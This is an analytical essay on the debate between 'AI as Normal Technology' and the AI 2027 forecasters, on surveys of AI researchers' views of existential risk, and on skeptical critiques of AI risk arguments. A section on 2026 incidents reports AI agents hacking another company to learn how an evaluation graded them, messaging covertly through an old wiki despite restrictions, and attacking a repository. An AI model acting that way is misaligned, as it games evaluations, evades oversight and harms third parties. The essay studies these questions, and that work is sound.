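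The reply errs more seriously on the limits of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The team objected that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to produce perfect forecasters, and that human forecasting had improved greatly since the 1980s through better methods. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the second point themselves, in a section titled "Human ability is not constrained by biology". In their guide, they asked whether Alexander thought they were claiming that someone from the savanna could predict a modern election. They had claimed that enormous amounts of computation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess, so well-trained people with simple tools can forecast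 nearly as well as is possible. The team was right that Narayanan and Kapoor had given little evidence for this, and it admitted in a footnote that the limit could turn out to be exactly where people are now.

The team accepts that audits and monitoring will help control AI while it is roughly as capable as people. It then borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. The team thinks a hostile superintelligence would be like Mossad, and that the only sensible plan is to avoid making it an enemy. The analogy works only if a system can become that powerful despite the controls, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

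The team has a stronger case against Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between speculative risks and others. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might be zero and research could settle whether it is. Their example was YR4, an asteroid with an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until astronomers took more measurements. They said that nuclear war was not speculative, because more observation would probably not resolve the uncertainty. The team replied that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either. Their distinction may be useful for deciding what to research, but it is a poor guide to which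 dangers to prepare for first.

The AI 2027 team was more careful when it had to guess at Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline. It could not get them to give dates, so it inferred from their comparison of AI with industrialization and electricity that they expected the next stage in 50 to 100 years. It called this "our guess at their position, not a real estimate they've made". It then argued that even a crisis that far off would be worth preparing for, just as people now wish earlier governments had built more houses and used antibiotics more sparingly.

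The team also disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects the normal-technology view, calling it false unless they defined safety research very narrowly. It said that papers on subjects such as bias outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major conferences. Roytburg and Miller found about equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, but their safety keywords covered much more than catastrophic misalignment.

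### Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to misreadings

Narayanan and Kapoor published their guide in September 2025, partly because the word "normal" had misled readers. They use the word to recommend treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not to call AI mundane or predictable or to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They expect surprises like those that cars and social media brought, and they gave "AI psychosis" among chatbot users as a recent example that most observers had not foreseen. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who think AI is exceptional.

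They were also unhappy with some of their new supporters. Interest in the essay rose after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor said that these readers might have misunderstood the essay, which predicts slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. The quality of a new model is therefore not evidence for or against their view. This is consistent, but it means that most news about AI can't test the theory. They did acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning that they repeatedly made themselves better at AI research.

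According to the guide, people can accept one half of the argument without the other. The economic half is that better models won't remove the barriers to adoption, and the safety half is that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A company director might find the first convincing from experience and have no opinion on the second.

Narayanan and Kapoor said they had no doubt that Alexander's reply was "a good-faith effort at dialogue", but that it "mostly talks past us". Alexander's team considers recursive self-improvement the main point of disagreement and was surprised at how little Narayanan and Kapoor had written about it. The two explained that they think the bottlenecks are outside the AI, where a better technical design can't remove them. They declined to answer point by point, since they would probably talk past him as well, and offered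 more moderated conversations, having already held eight to ten with various people over the past year. They also credited Kokotajlo with a 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 that proved "eerily accurate" about the technology, though mostly wrong about its social effects, and noted that he had graciously conceded the second point in a discussion with one of them.

### What the two teams signed together

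In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint article, which the others revised until it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. The most important agreement is that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, but would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

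They also agree about much of the near future. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025. None of them would be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Yet they thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including François Chollet's ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's scores on that test already make the forecast look accurate.

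Each team signed statements its critics might not have expected. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that alignment is unsolved and important to research, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. The *AI 2027* authors agreed that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. Both teams called for independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more expertise in government, and both said that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Neither wanted current AI to have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

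The two teams expected such similar things before 2029 that most news from those years can't show which team is right. Kapoor and colleagues said they were working on measurements that could show this. The article indicates where the two forecasts differ.

| What might happen | The *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems fully automate AI research | Progress would accelerate dramatically | A shortage of real-world data and other outside limits would slow it |
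| AI beats experts on benchmarks | Some benchmarks show how close automated AI research is | Success does not mean that AI can do the job |
| AI still fails at simple tasks | Plausibly fixed within five years, and probably within ten | Likely to take much longer |
| People compete with AI for work | AI will be able to do virtually everything people do | People will do many jobs better than the best AI for at least 50 years |
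| AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Controls would fail without alignment | Controls outside the model would help manage it |

The first row would provide the best evidence soonest, because several companies are trying to automate their research. It would also test the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed in their guide. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard began as a way to compare AI agents, and in September 2025 they planned to turn it into an early warning system for when agents can transform particular kinds of work.

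### The reply and the four questions

The AI Futures Project's reply easily passes three of the four questions but does less well on accuracy. The team attributes none of the disagreement to motive or stupidity. At its most dismissive, it calls Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about crime-prediction software a "relic" of 2010s debates, which is a claim about the evidence that readers can check. It discusses two named people and quotes them at length. It also makes fun of its own side. In a footnote, the team reports asking ChatGPT for more examples of problems people should have prepared for earlier, without saying why it wanted them, and getting AI alignment as the fifth suggestion.

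The reply also leaves room for further debate. It thanks Narayanan and Kapoor for putting so much effort into their debates, calls them "honorable foils", and estimates they are "75% allies and only 25% opponents". Henry Farrell, a political scientist, called the reply "grumpy" in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. That description fits the passage about Grok but not the ending. Alexander's team sometimes misread Narayanan and Kapoor, but it had read and debated them, and some of its members later signed a joint article with them.

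Narayanan and Kapoor were harsher about other opponents. In their guide, they called most of the commentary on how quickly AI is spreading "simply unserious", and they often referred to "AI boosters" without saying whom they meant. They also suggested a psychological reason why people believe in rapid adoption. Each new chatbot ability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, which makes adoption feel like a tsunami. They said they had felt this too, and had at first wrongly dismissed the feeling as a cognitive bias.

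### Whether people believe it because they want to

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), which also appeared on LessWrong, a blogger gave a less flattering explanation for the success of "AI as Normal Technology". The blogger wrote that the essay is still popular "primarily because people would like it to be true, myself included", and that people cling to its reassuring view because the alternative is frightening.

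Wishful thinking may explain why some readers like the essay, but the blogger gave no evidence about readers. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries told them the essay matched what they were seeing at work. Neither explanation comes from a survey. The essay is also not wholly reassuring, since it predicts that AI may worsen inequality, surveillance and working conditions. People can like frightening stories too, and a view's popularity doesn't affect whether it is true.

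This is a mild answer to the second question, because the blogger was calling readers wishful, themselves included, rather than Narayanan and Kapoor. Elsewhere in the post, the blogger comes closer to accusing the two of bad faith, saying that they are trying to "pretend" AI is normal and doubting that they really believe capabilities will keep increasing. But the blogger follows these remarks with a long argument and invites corrections.

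Its best argument concerns chess. Narayanan and Kapoor think that machines dominate chess because of their speed, and that speed matters little in most other work. The blogger recalled that a human and a computer working together once played better than either alone, until the human stopped adding anything, around 2013. The blogger also cited protein shape prediction, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good counterexample to the idea that AI beats people only where speed counts, but Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for a few such tasks, and their prediction was about forecasting and persuasion.

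The blogger thought both predictions were already failing. A Forecasting Research Institute study had found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public and might match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Another study had found GPT-4 more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it had information about its opponent. These results count against the view that AI cannot reach human ability. But matching the best forecasters would fall short of meaningfully outperforming a trained team with software, and a model can win a debate without getting anyone to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor specified acting against one's own interests because earlier tests had asked people to sacrifice little or nothing.

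The post is less accurate on biological weapons. The blogger considers them the most concrete catastrophic risk because an AI system could help someone make one without acting on its own. The blogger objects that Narayanan and Kapoor treat every catastrophe as a case of AI going rogue, but Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misuse separately from misalignment. They call the risk of bioweapons "real" and recommend controlling dangerous materials and screening orders for them. These measures may be inadequate, but the blogger should have argued against them. One commenter complained that the post mostly repeated Alexander's reply. The blogger admitted a good deal of overlap and said they had not seen the reply until after publishing.

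Others objected to the name. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on a forum popular with effective altruists, a reader noted that Narayanan had described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to an AI adviser. The reader doubted that such a system could fall far short of general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the executive still decides whether to follow the advice, but a company that always followed it would in effect have given up control.

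Farrell thinks both teams overlook how language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any person can and often treat people without mercy. On this view, AI is one more stage in a long transformation that began with the Industrial Revolution, and computer scientists are not the best people to explain its social effects. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also published by the Knight Institute, are more scornful. They write that people who speculate about general intelligence treat it less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone. This describes a whole group by its most excitable members, and it doesn't fit *AI 2027*, whose authors think the technology may kill everyone.

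### The incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor kept to their position in 2026. Their page *At a glance* lists essays from that year including "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't" (June) and "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research" (August), the second drawing on two case studies. The word "yet" leaves open the possibility that AI will later do such research, which would be a step toward the self-improvement that they said would make their thesis less likely.

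By November 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had each postponed their April median estimate for strong AGI by two to four years. Kokotajlo's estimate was now 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which at more than 13,000 words was their longest discussion of safety since the original essay. They reported that hundreds of agents had got onto the internet and hacked the company to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents had used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions or had attacked a software repository. Kapoor and Narayanan described their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They said the safety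 community had largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and that it expects alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly.

The incidents complicate their 2025 argument that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early tests in less critical settings, long before anyone trusted it with anything important. OpenAI's agents did misbehave during a test, as that argument predicts, but the test itself harmed another company. The incidents also complicate the suggestion by Alexander's team that controls might hold until AI became superhuman, because ordinary controls failed against systems that were not superhuman. Both teams had agreed the previous November that AI systems would continue to be misaligned in ways that evaluations miss, and that nobody should rely on alignment alone.

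## Have the critics engaged with the arguments? Evidence from surveys and interviews

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued with safety writers at length, so it would be unfair to accuse them of ignoring the other side. Safety writers more often make that accusation about skeptics in general, or about the thousands of machine learning researchers who never write about AI risk. Since 2022, several teams have asked those researchers what they know and think about the subject. Their answers support a weaker charge than safety writers usually make.

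### Three meanings of the charge

A critic accused of not engaging with the argument for existential risk may never have encountered it. She may have encountered it but answered a different argument, as Dafoe and Russell said Etzioni did when he replied to Bostrom with a survey about timing. Or she may have answered the argument itself and remained unpersuaded. In that case the accusation is false, though a safety writer who finds her answer weak may still make it.

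Explaining the argument can help someone who has never heard it, but is useless and rather insulting to someone who has already answered it. A survey can identify people who have never heard the argument by asking them. A reader needs a person's own words to tell whether that person has answered the wrong argument.

In his introduction to *Existential risk from AI*, an episode of the Towards Data Science podcast he hosted, Jeremie Harris politely made the charge that critics have not engaged with the arguments. He thought the arguments for existential risk were sound but "aren't widely enough understood". He also thought people should hear from skeptics, such as his guest, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots"). Field (2025) makes the charge more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, concluding that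 skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement".

A safety writer on a forum popular with effective altruists similarly said that most machine learning researchers haven't thought much about catastrophe and don't have reasons for thinking it very unlikely. The writer blamed four habits of mind, including waiting for an undeniable alarm before acting and treating extinction as remote and abstract. The writer also cited a survey in which 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad (Katja Grace, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022).

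These two claims are hard to reconcile. If most researchers have hardly thought about the question, their probabilities are guesses and can't show that the field privately agrees with safety writers. One reader of the post suggested that many researchers have no settled probability of extinction because they don't accept abstract arguments as strong evidence without data. This attitude may be a mistake when the danger is unprecedented, but a researcher who holds it has a reason for setting the argument aside, which is different from never having encountered it.

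### What Field's 111 experts knew

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers at ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that was funding the survey. Each had to have at least a year's experience in machine learning after graduating, or one peer-reviewed paper.

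Very few of the respondents were safety researchers. Field says that 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% worked on safety. Those percentages fit 86 people, not 111, so eight would be safety researchers. Field's average scores for safety researchers on nine statements are all multiples of one seventh, so it seems only seven of them rated the statements.

Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. The five answers were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The table gives the results for the safety concepts, with the middle column calculated by subtraction.

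| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

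Field's abstract mistakenly states that only 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little about it or more, and the share who had heard of it must be higher, because the remaining 63% includes people who chose "heard of it".

Respondents could also know the idea without knowing its name. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% agreed with this statement while knowing little or nothing of the term. Asking only about the term therefore exaggerates how many people have never encountered the argument.

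Field found that opinions formed two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to think that advanced systems would develop drives of their own and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with the "tool" view knew less about safety concepts and wanted AGI sooner.

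Field's clusters are groups of opinions, linked by correlations as low as 0.25, so many people must hold some opinions from each cluster. While 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, so they doubted the size of the risk but supported studying it.

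### How strong the link with concern is

Field found a real but modest link between unfamiliarity and low concern. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Squaring the correlation shows that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion, yet Field calls the relationship strong in the conclusion.

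The differences look larger as percentages. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the first group was about 25 of the 111 respondents (23%), so the 15% is about four people. The seven safety researchers' average score was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, so none of them can have agreed with the statement. If all seven were among the 25, then about four of the other 18 agreed, or 22%. These seven people, who had chosen safety as a career, could therefore account for about a quarter of the gap.

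Field also tested the effect of showing people the arguments. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages, and respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading it.

- An excerpt by Stuart Russell summarized the fears about alignment.
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", by the computer scientist Bill Joy, concentrated on the dangers of other technologies.
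- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" gave a vivid account of the near future.
- A WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction, served as the baseline.

Respondents became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

If people were skeptical mainly because nobody had explained the argument to them, an explanation by Russell should have moved them more than a news article did. The experiment is weak evidence against that idea because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 for each passage. Field suggests that people may have been defensive, or that their worldviews are hard to shift. Some of the written comments are ordinary objections. One respondent briefly addressed the argument in the passage,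 complaining that the author had extrapolated from a few points on a graph and that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest possible length.

The safety researchers also had gaps, knowing less than the other groups about machine learning, especially harder ideas such as Markov random fields, which show which variables in a problem directly influence one another. There were only seven or eight of them, most from one fellowship, so the comparison may not hold for safety researchers elsewhere. Still, a machine learning researcher could use Field's reasoning to argue that safety writers worry because they don't understand the technology. Safety writers would rightly want their arguments answered before anyone accepted that explanation, and skeptics can ask for the same.

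### What researchers said when Gates gave them the arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or another leading conference. Gates summarized two arguments and asked what each person thought. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, which is the idea of instrumental convergence, though Gates's summary did not use the term.

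Of the researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. They split fairly evenly over whether each argument was valid. Those who rejected the argument about incentives mostly said that designers would choose an objective that avoided the problem, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. LeCun had made both points in 2019. Those who rejected the argument about intentions said that testing would reveal faults before anyone relied on the system, that engineers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or that society already copes with people whose aims conflict.

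The interviews are better evidence than a vocabulary test because the researchers had just heard the argument. Many who rejected it gave relevant reasons within minutes. Safety writers have replies to those reasons, such as Byrnes's argument that nobody knows how to write a safe cost function, and a researcher new to the subject would probably not know them. But if "engaging" means having an answer to the latest reply, a critic can always fall short, and safety writers haven't fully engaged with skeptics either.

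When Gates followed up with the researchers five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. Thirty people said at some point in their interviews that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date for it. These results are more encouraging for safety writers than Field's, perhaps because an interviewer, unlike a written passage, can answer objections. Gates had no comparison group, however, and people may exaggerate the effect of a friendly conversation when the interviewer asks about it.

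In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates reported discovering many gaps in their own understanding while interviewing 97 AI researchers. Gates also worried that young effective altruists sometimes imagine AI researchers as a crowd of people like themselves who are waiting to be influenced. This is a warning about a stereotype, though a kinder one than Janis had in mind.

The figures on who had heard of AI safety are now old. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in a post that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10% and that his company still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Almost all AI researchers must have heard such claims by now. But many people treated his post as a public relations blunder or as marketing, so hearing the claim did not always lead them to consider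 the reasons for it.

### What a probability of extinction measures

Katja Grace leads the AI Impacts surveys that produce the best-known figures on extinction. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% in most versions of the question and 10% in one. Safety writers often cite such figures as evidence that concern is widespread among experts.

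Melanie Mitchell examined an earlier version of this claim, that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and said she was not convinced by the survey behind it. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, recommended her post and criticized Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and others for repeating the claim. "Kill everyone" is the wrong summary, because some of the questions included severe disempowerment and others asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

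Another mistaken complaint is that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. In 2023, Grace's team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question. Only about a quarter of respondents saw the version about the next hundred years, but at least 95% of respondents answered the version they were given.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some were based on the assumption that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took the survey but regretted it, partly because the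 questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

If Dietterich is right, a researcher can give a 5% chance of extinction without having encountered the argument for it. Other evidence suggests that such estimates can change easily. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports another team's finding that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower if they were shown the odds of some rare events before answering, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that researchers have more practice with numbers, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5.

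Dietterich had read the questions and had reasons for rejecting them, but he appears in the results only as one of the 85% who didn't respond. AI Impacts later let people explain why they were declining. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that the team had not invited authors from the two main conferences on AI and ethics. The people who declined and those who weren't invited may both include skeptics who know the argument well.

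### One worry each

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had recently published papers on AI and related fields. The team analyzed 4,260 responses, from 4.3% of the people emailed, in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and at greater length in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The later paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey.

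The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.4% who named the public's misunderstanding of AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure a "corrective" to the emphasis on existential risk, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The figure is good evidence that most researchers have other priorities, but weaker evidence about whether they think the risk is real, because each person named only their greatest worry. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Yet 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with treating AI as normal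 technology, though the team did not define AGI.

Karanam, who read and coded most of the answers, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because another group (4.0%) worried about alignment and control. Adding those who named advanced AI, human disempowerment or unspecified fears about safety gives at most 12%, and the total may be lower because the team could assign an answer to more than one category. Many of those answers were not about extinction.

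The UCL team did not ask whether people had encountered the argument for existential risk, so its results can't show how many had. A few answers suggest that some people were rejecting a different argument. One researcher dismissed a rogue superintelligence "in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario" and feared what armies and greedy companies would do with simpler systems. That is a reasonable priority, but Russell's coffee robot example doesn't depend on the robot being conscious or malicious, so an objection to film villains doesn't answer him.

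The UCL and AI Impacts teams criticize each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as prophets and hides their uncertainty. Grace notes that the UCL team's response rate was much lower than her own 15% and that the team excluded about 20% of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues say they used responses only from people who had ticked a consent box, and admit that their respondents probably were not a perfect sample of the field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) adds that the survey took place before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

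O'Donovan and colleagues note that scientists have often blamed the public's mistrust of a technology on ignorance, an explanation that social research has shown to be flawed. The UCL team found that AI researchers tend to think of the public in this way. Safety writers make the same assumption about AI researchers when they say that those researchers would be worried if they knew more.

### Why familiarity and concern go together

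Field's correlation could exist even if reading about AI risk never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI from the start. Half of them read the safety literature, as do a tenth of the other 900, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 140 readers, 50 are worried, or 36%. Of the 860 who didn't read it, 50 are worried, or about 6%. Someone who surveyed all 1,000 would find that readers were about six times as likely to be worried, and might conclude that reading had caused the worry.

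Worried people have more reason to read the literature, and some take jobs in AI safety. In an early 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI topics at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that misaligned AI would drastically reduce the value of the future. One forum reader compared citing this survey to quoting specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom are theists, as evidence of what philosophers in general think. Those specialists know the arguments for God best, but many chose the subject because they already believed.

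Expecting very capable AI may also make researchers both more familiar with AI safety ideas and more concerned about the risks. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Gates's interviewees were also more likely to accept the arguments if they thought AGI would happen at some point. A researcher who doesn't expect very capable AI has little reason to study how to control it, and learning the term "instrumental convergence" would not change that expectation.

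Learning the arguments may still have some effect. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. But according to AI Impacts, those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for skepticism, their median should have been clearly lower.

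Field's readings were randomly assigned but brief, and Gates's longer conversations had no comparison group. A better test would randomly assign some skeptical researchers to several long conversations with someone who knows the arguments and others to conversations on another topic, then question both groups months later.

### From the average researcher to LeCun and Narayanan

Field sets out to explain why experts disagree as widely as Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it near zero. Unfamiliarity can't explain LeCun's estimate, because in 2019 he correctly stated the argument for instrumental convergence and gave five answers to it, though those answers may be wrong. Field's result about 111 mostly anonymous experts can't be assumed to apply to LeCun individually.

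Researchers who argue about AI risk in public are unusual because they care enough about the subject to write about it. Narayanan has co-written two long essays on whether people can control AI, and Dietterich read the AI Impacts questions closely enough to object to their assumptions. A safety writer can still accuse such people of answering the wrong argument, but has to point to where they did so. For example, one could fairly say that LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee covers only a single cup. LeCun could reply to that, but the complaint that most machine learning researchers have never heard of instrumental convergence gives him little to respond to.

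## Skeptical critiques that received serious replies

Ben Garfinkel, who was a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, knew the argument for existential risk well. In 2020 he spent 158 minutes on a podcast explaining his doubts about it. Several other people who work on AI safety, or close to it, have also published long criticisms of the argument. Safety writers mostly wrote long, friendly replies to these critics, which suggests that they do not treat all doubt as stupidity or bad faith. The replies did not always come from the people being criticized.

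### Garfinkel on the classic arguments

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview published by 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good. The classic arguments, found in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's early essays, typically describe a single AI system that leaps quickly from modest abilities to far more than human ones. Garfinkel thought progress might well be smoother, in which case people would meet many weaker systems first and could learn from their failures.

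He also doubted that abstract principles could show as much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Together with instrumental convergence, it suggests that most possible superintelligent systems would be dangerous. But engineers don't pick a system at random from all possible ones. Most ways of bolting aircraft parts together produce something that can't fly, but that is very little evidence about whether a designed and tested airliner is safe.

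According to 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel supported the continued growth of AI safety research and considered work on AI among the best ways to do good. But he complained that people had given millions of dollars and changed careers because of arguments that had received too little scrutiny.

*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* introduces 80 minutes of video from two reading group meetings spent answering him, and "strongly" recommends his interview. Garfinkel also took questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he listed "the obvious impossibility of building machines that are larger than humans" among his research topics. He had co-written the parody on that subject that Scott Alexander's team later used against Narayanan and Kapoor.

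The best reply came from a forum commenter, who thought the classic arguments were sound but that people had applied them too literally. Later arguments for AI risk combine the same principles with further premises and evidence, so the commenter thought the principles still deserved credit. This concedes much of what Garfinkel wanted, since it means the principles can't establish the danger on their own. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), a blog post from the year before, had raised a related worry. It noted a surprising number of different arguments for the same conclusion and took this as weak evidence against their quality, because the conclusion had stayed the same while the reasons for it changed.

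Some people changed their minds. One listener lowered their estimate of the chance of a takeoff lasting less than six months this century from 10–30% to 5–20% after the interview. They had put it at about 50% after reading *Superintelligence*.

Opinion in the field was already moving in that direction. In August 2020, 75 AI safety and governance researchers answered a survey about how an AI catastrophe would happen if one did, and 69% had lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario since their first year in the field. The interview was only a month old, so it can't explain much of the change. The change could simply mean that other scenarios had come to seem likelier, but it suggests that these researchers were willing to question the field's founding story.

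### Whether a system with goals must have dangerous ones

In August 2022, Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists holes in the argument that AI poses an existential risk. She first reduced the argument to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. After each hole, she described what the world might look like if it turned out to matter, which gave readers something to check against events.

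Her most interesting objections concern the step from having goals to having dangerous ones. The argument works well for a utility maximizer, an agent that scores every outcome and always does whatever it expects to score highest. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they will fight over energy.

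Grace used the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems that push toward a goal but have no tendency to turn themselves into better maximizers. She imagined a robot that keeps a house tidy using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The robot would not look for strange new ways to tidy the house.

Companies might prefer less single-minded systems, too. A system that schemes on its owner's behalf is useful only if its goals are exactly right. If small errors in a maximizer's goals lead to disaster, they will also cause smaller and more frequent trouble for customers, who will then have a reason to buy something else. Grace noted that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who promote the company in unforeseen ways.

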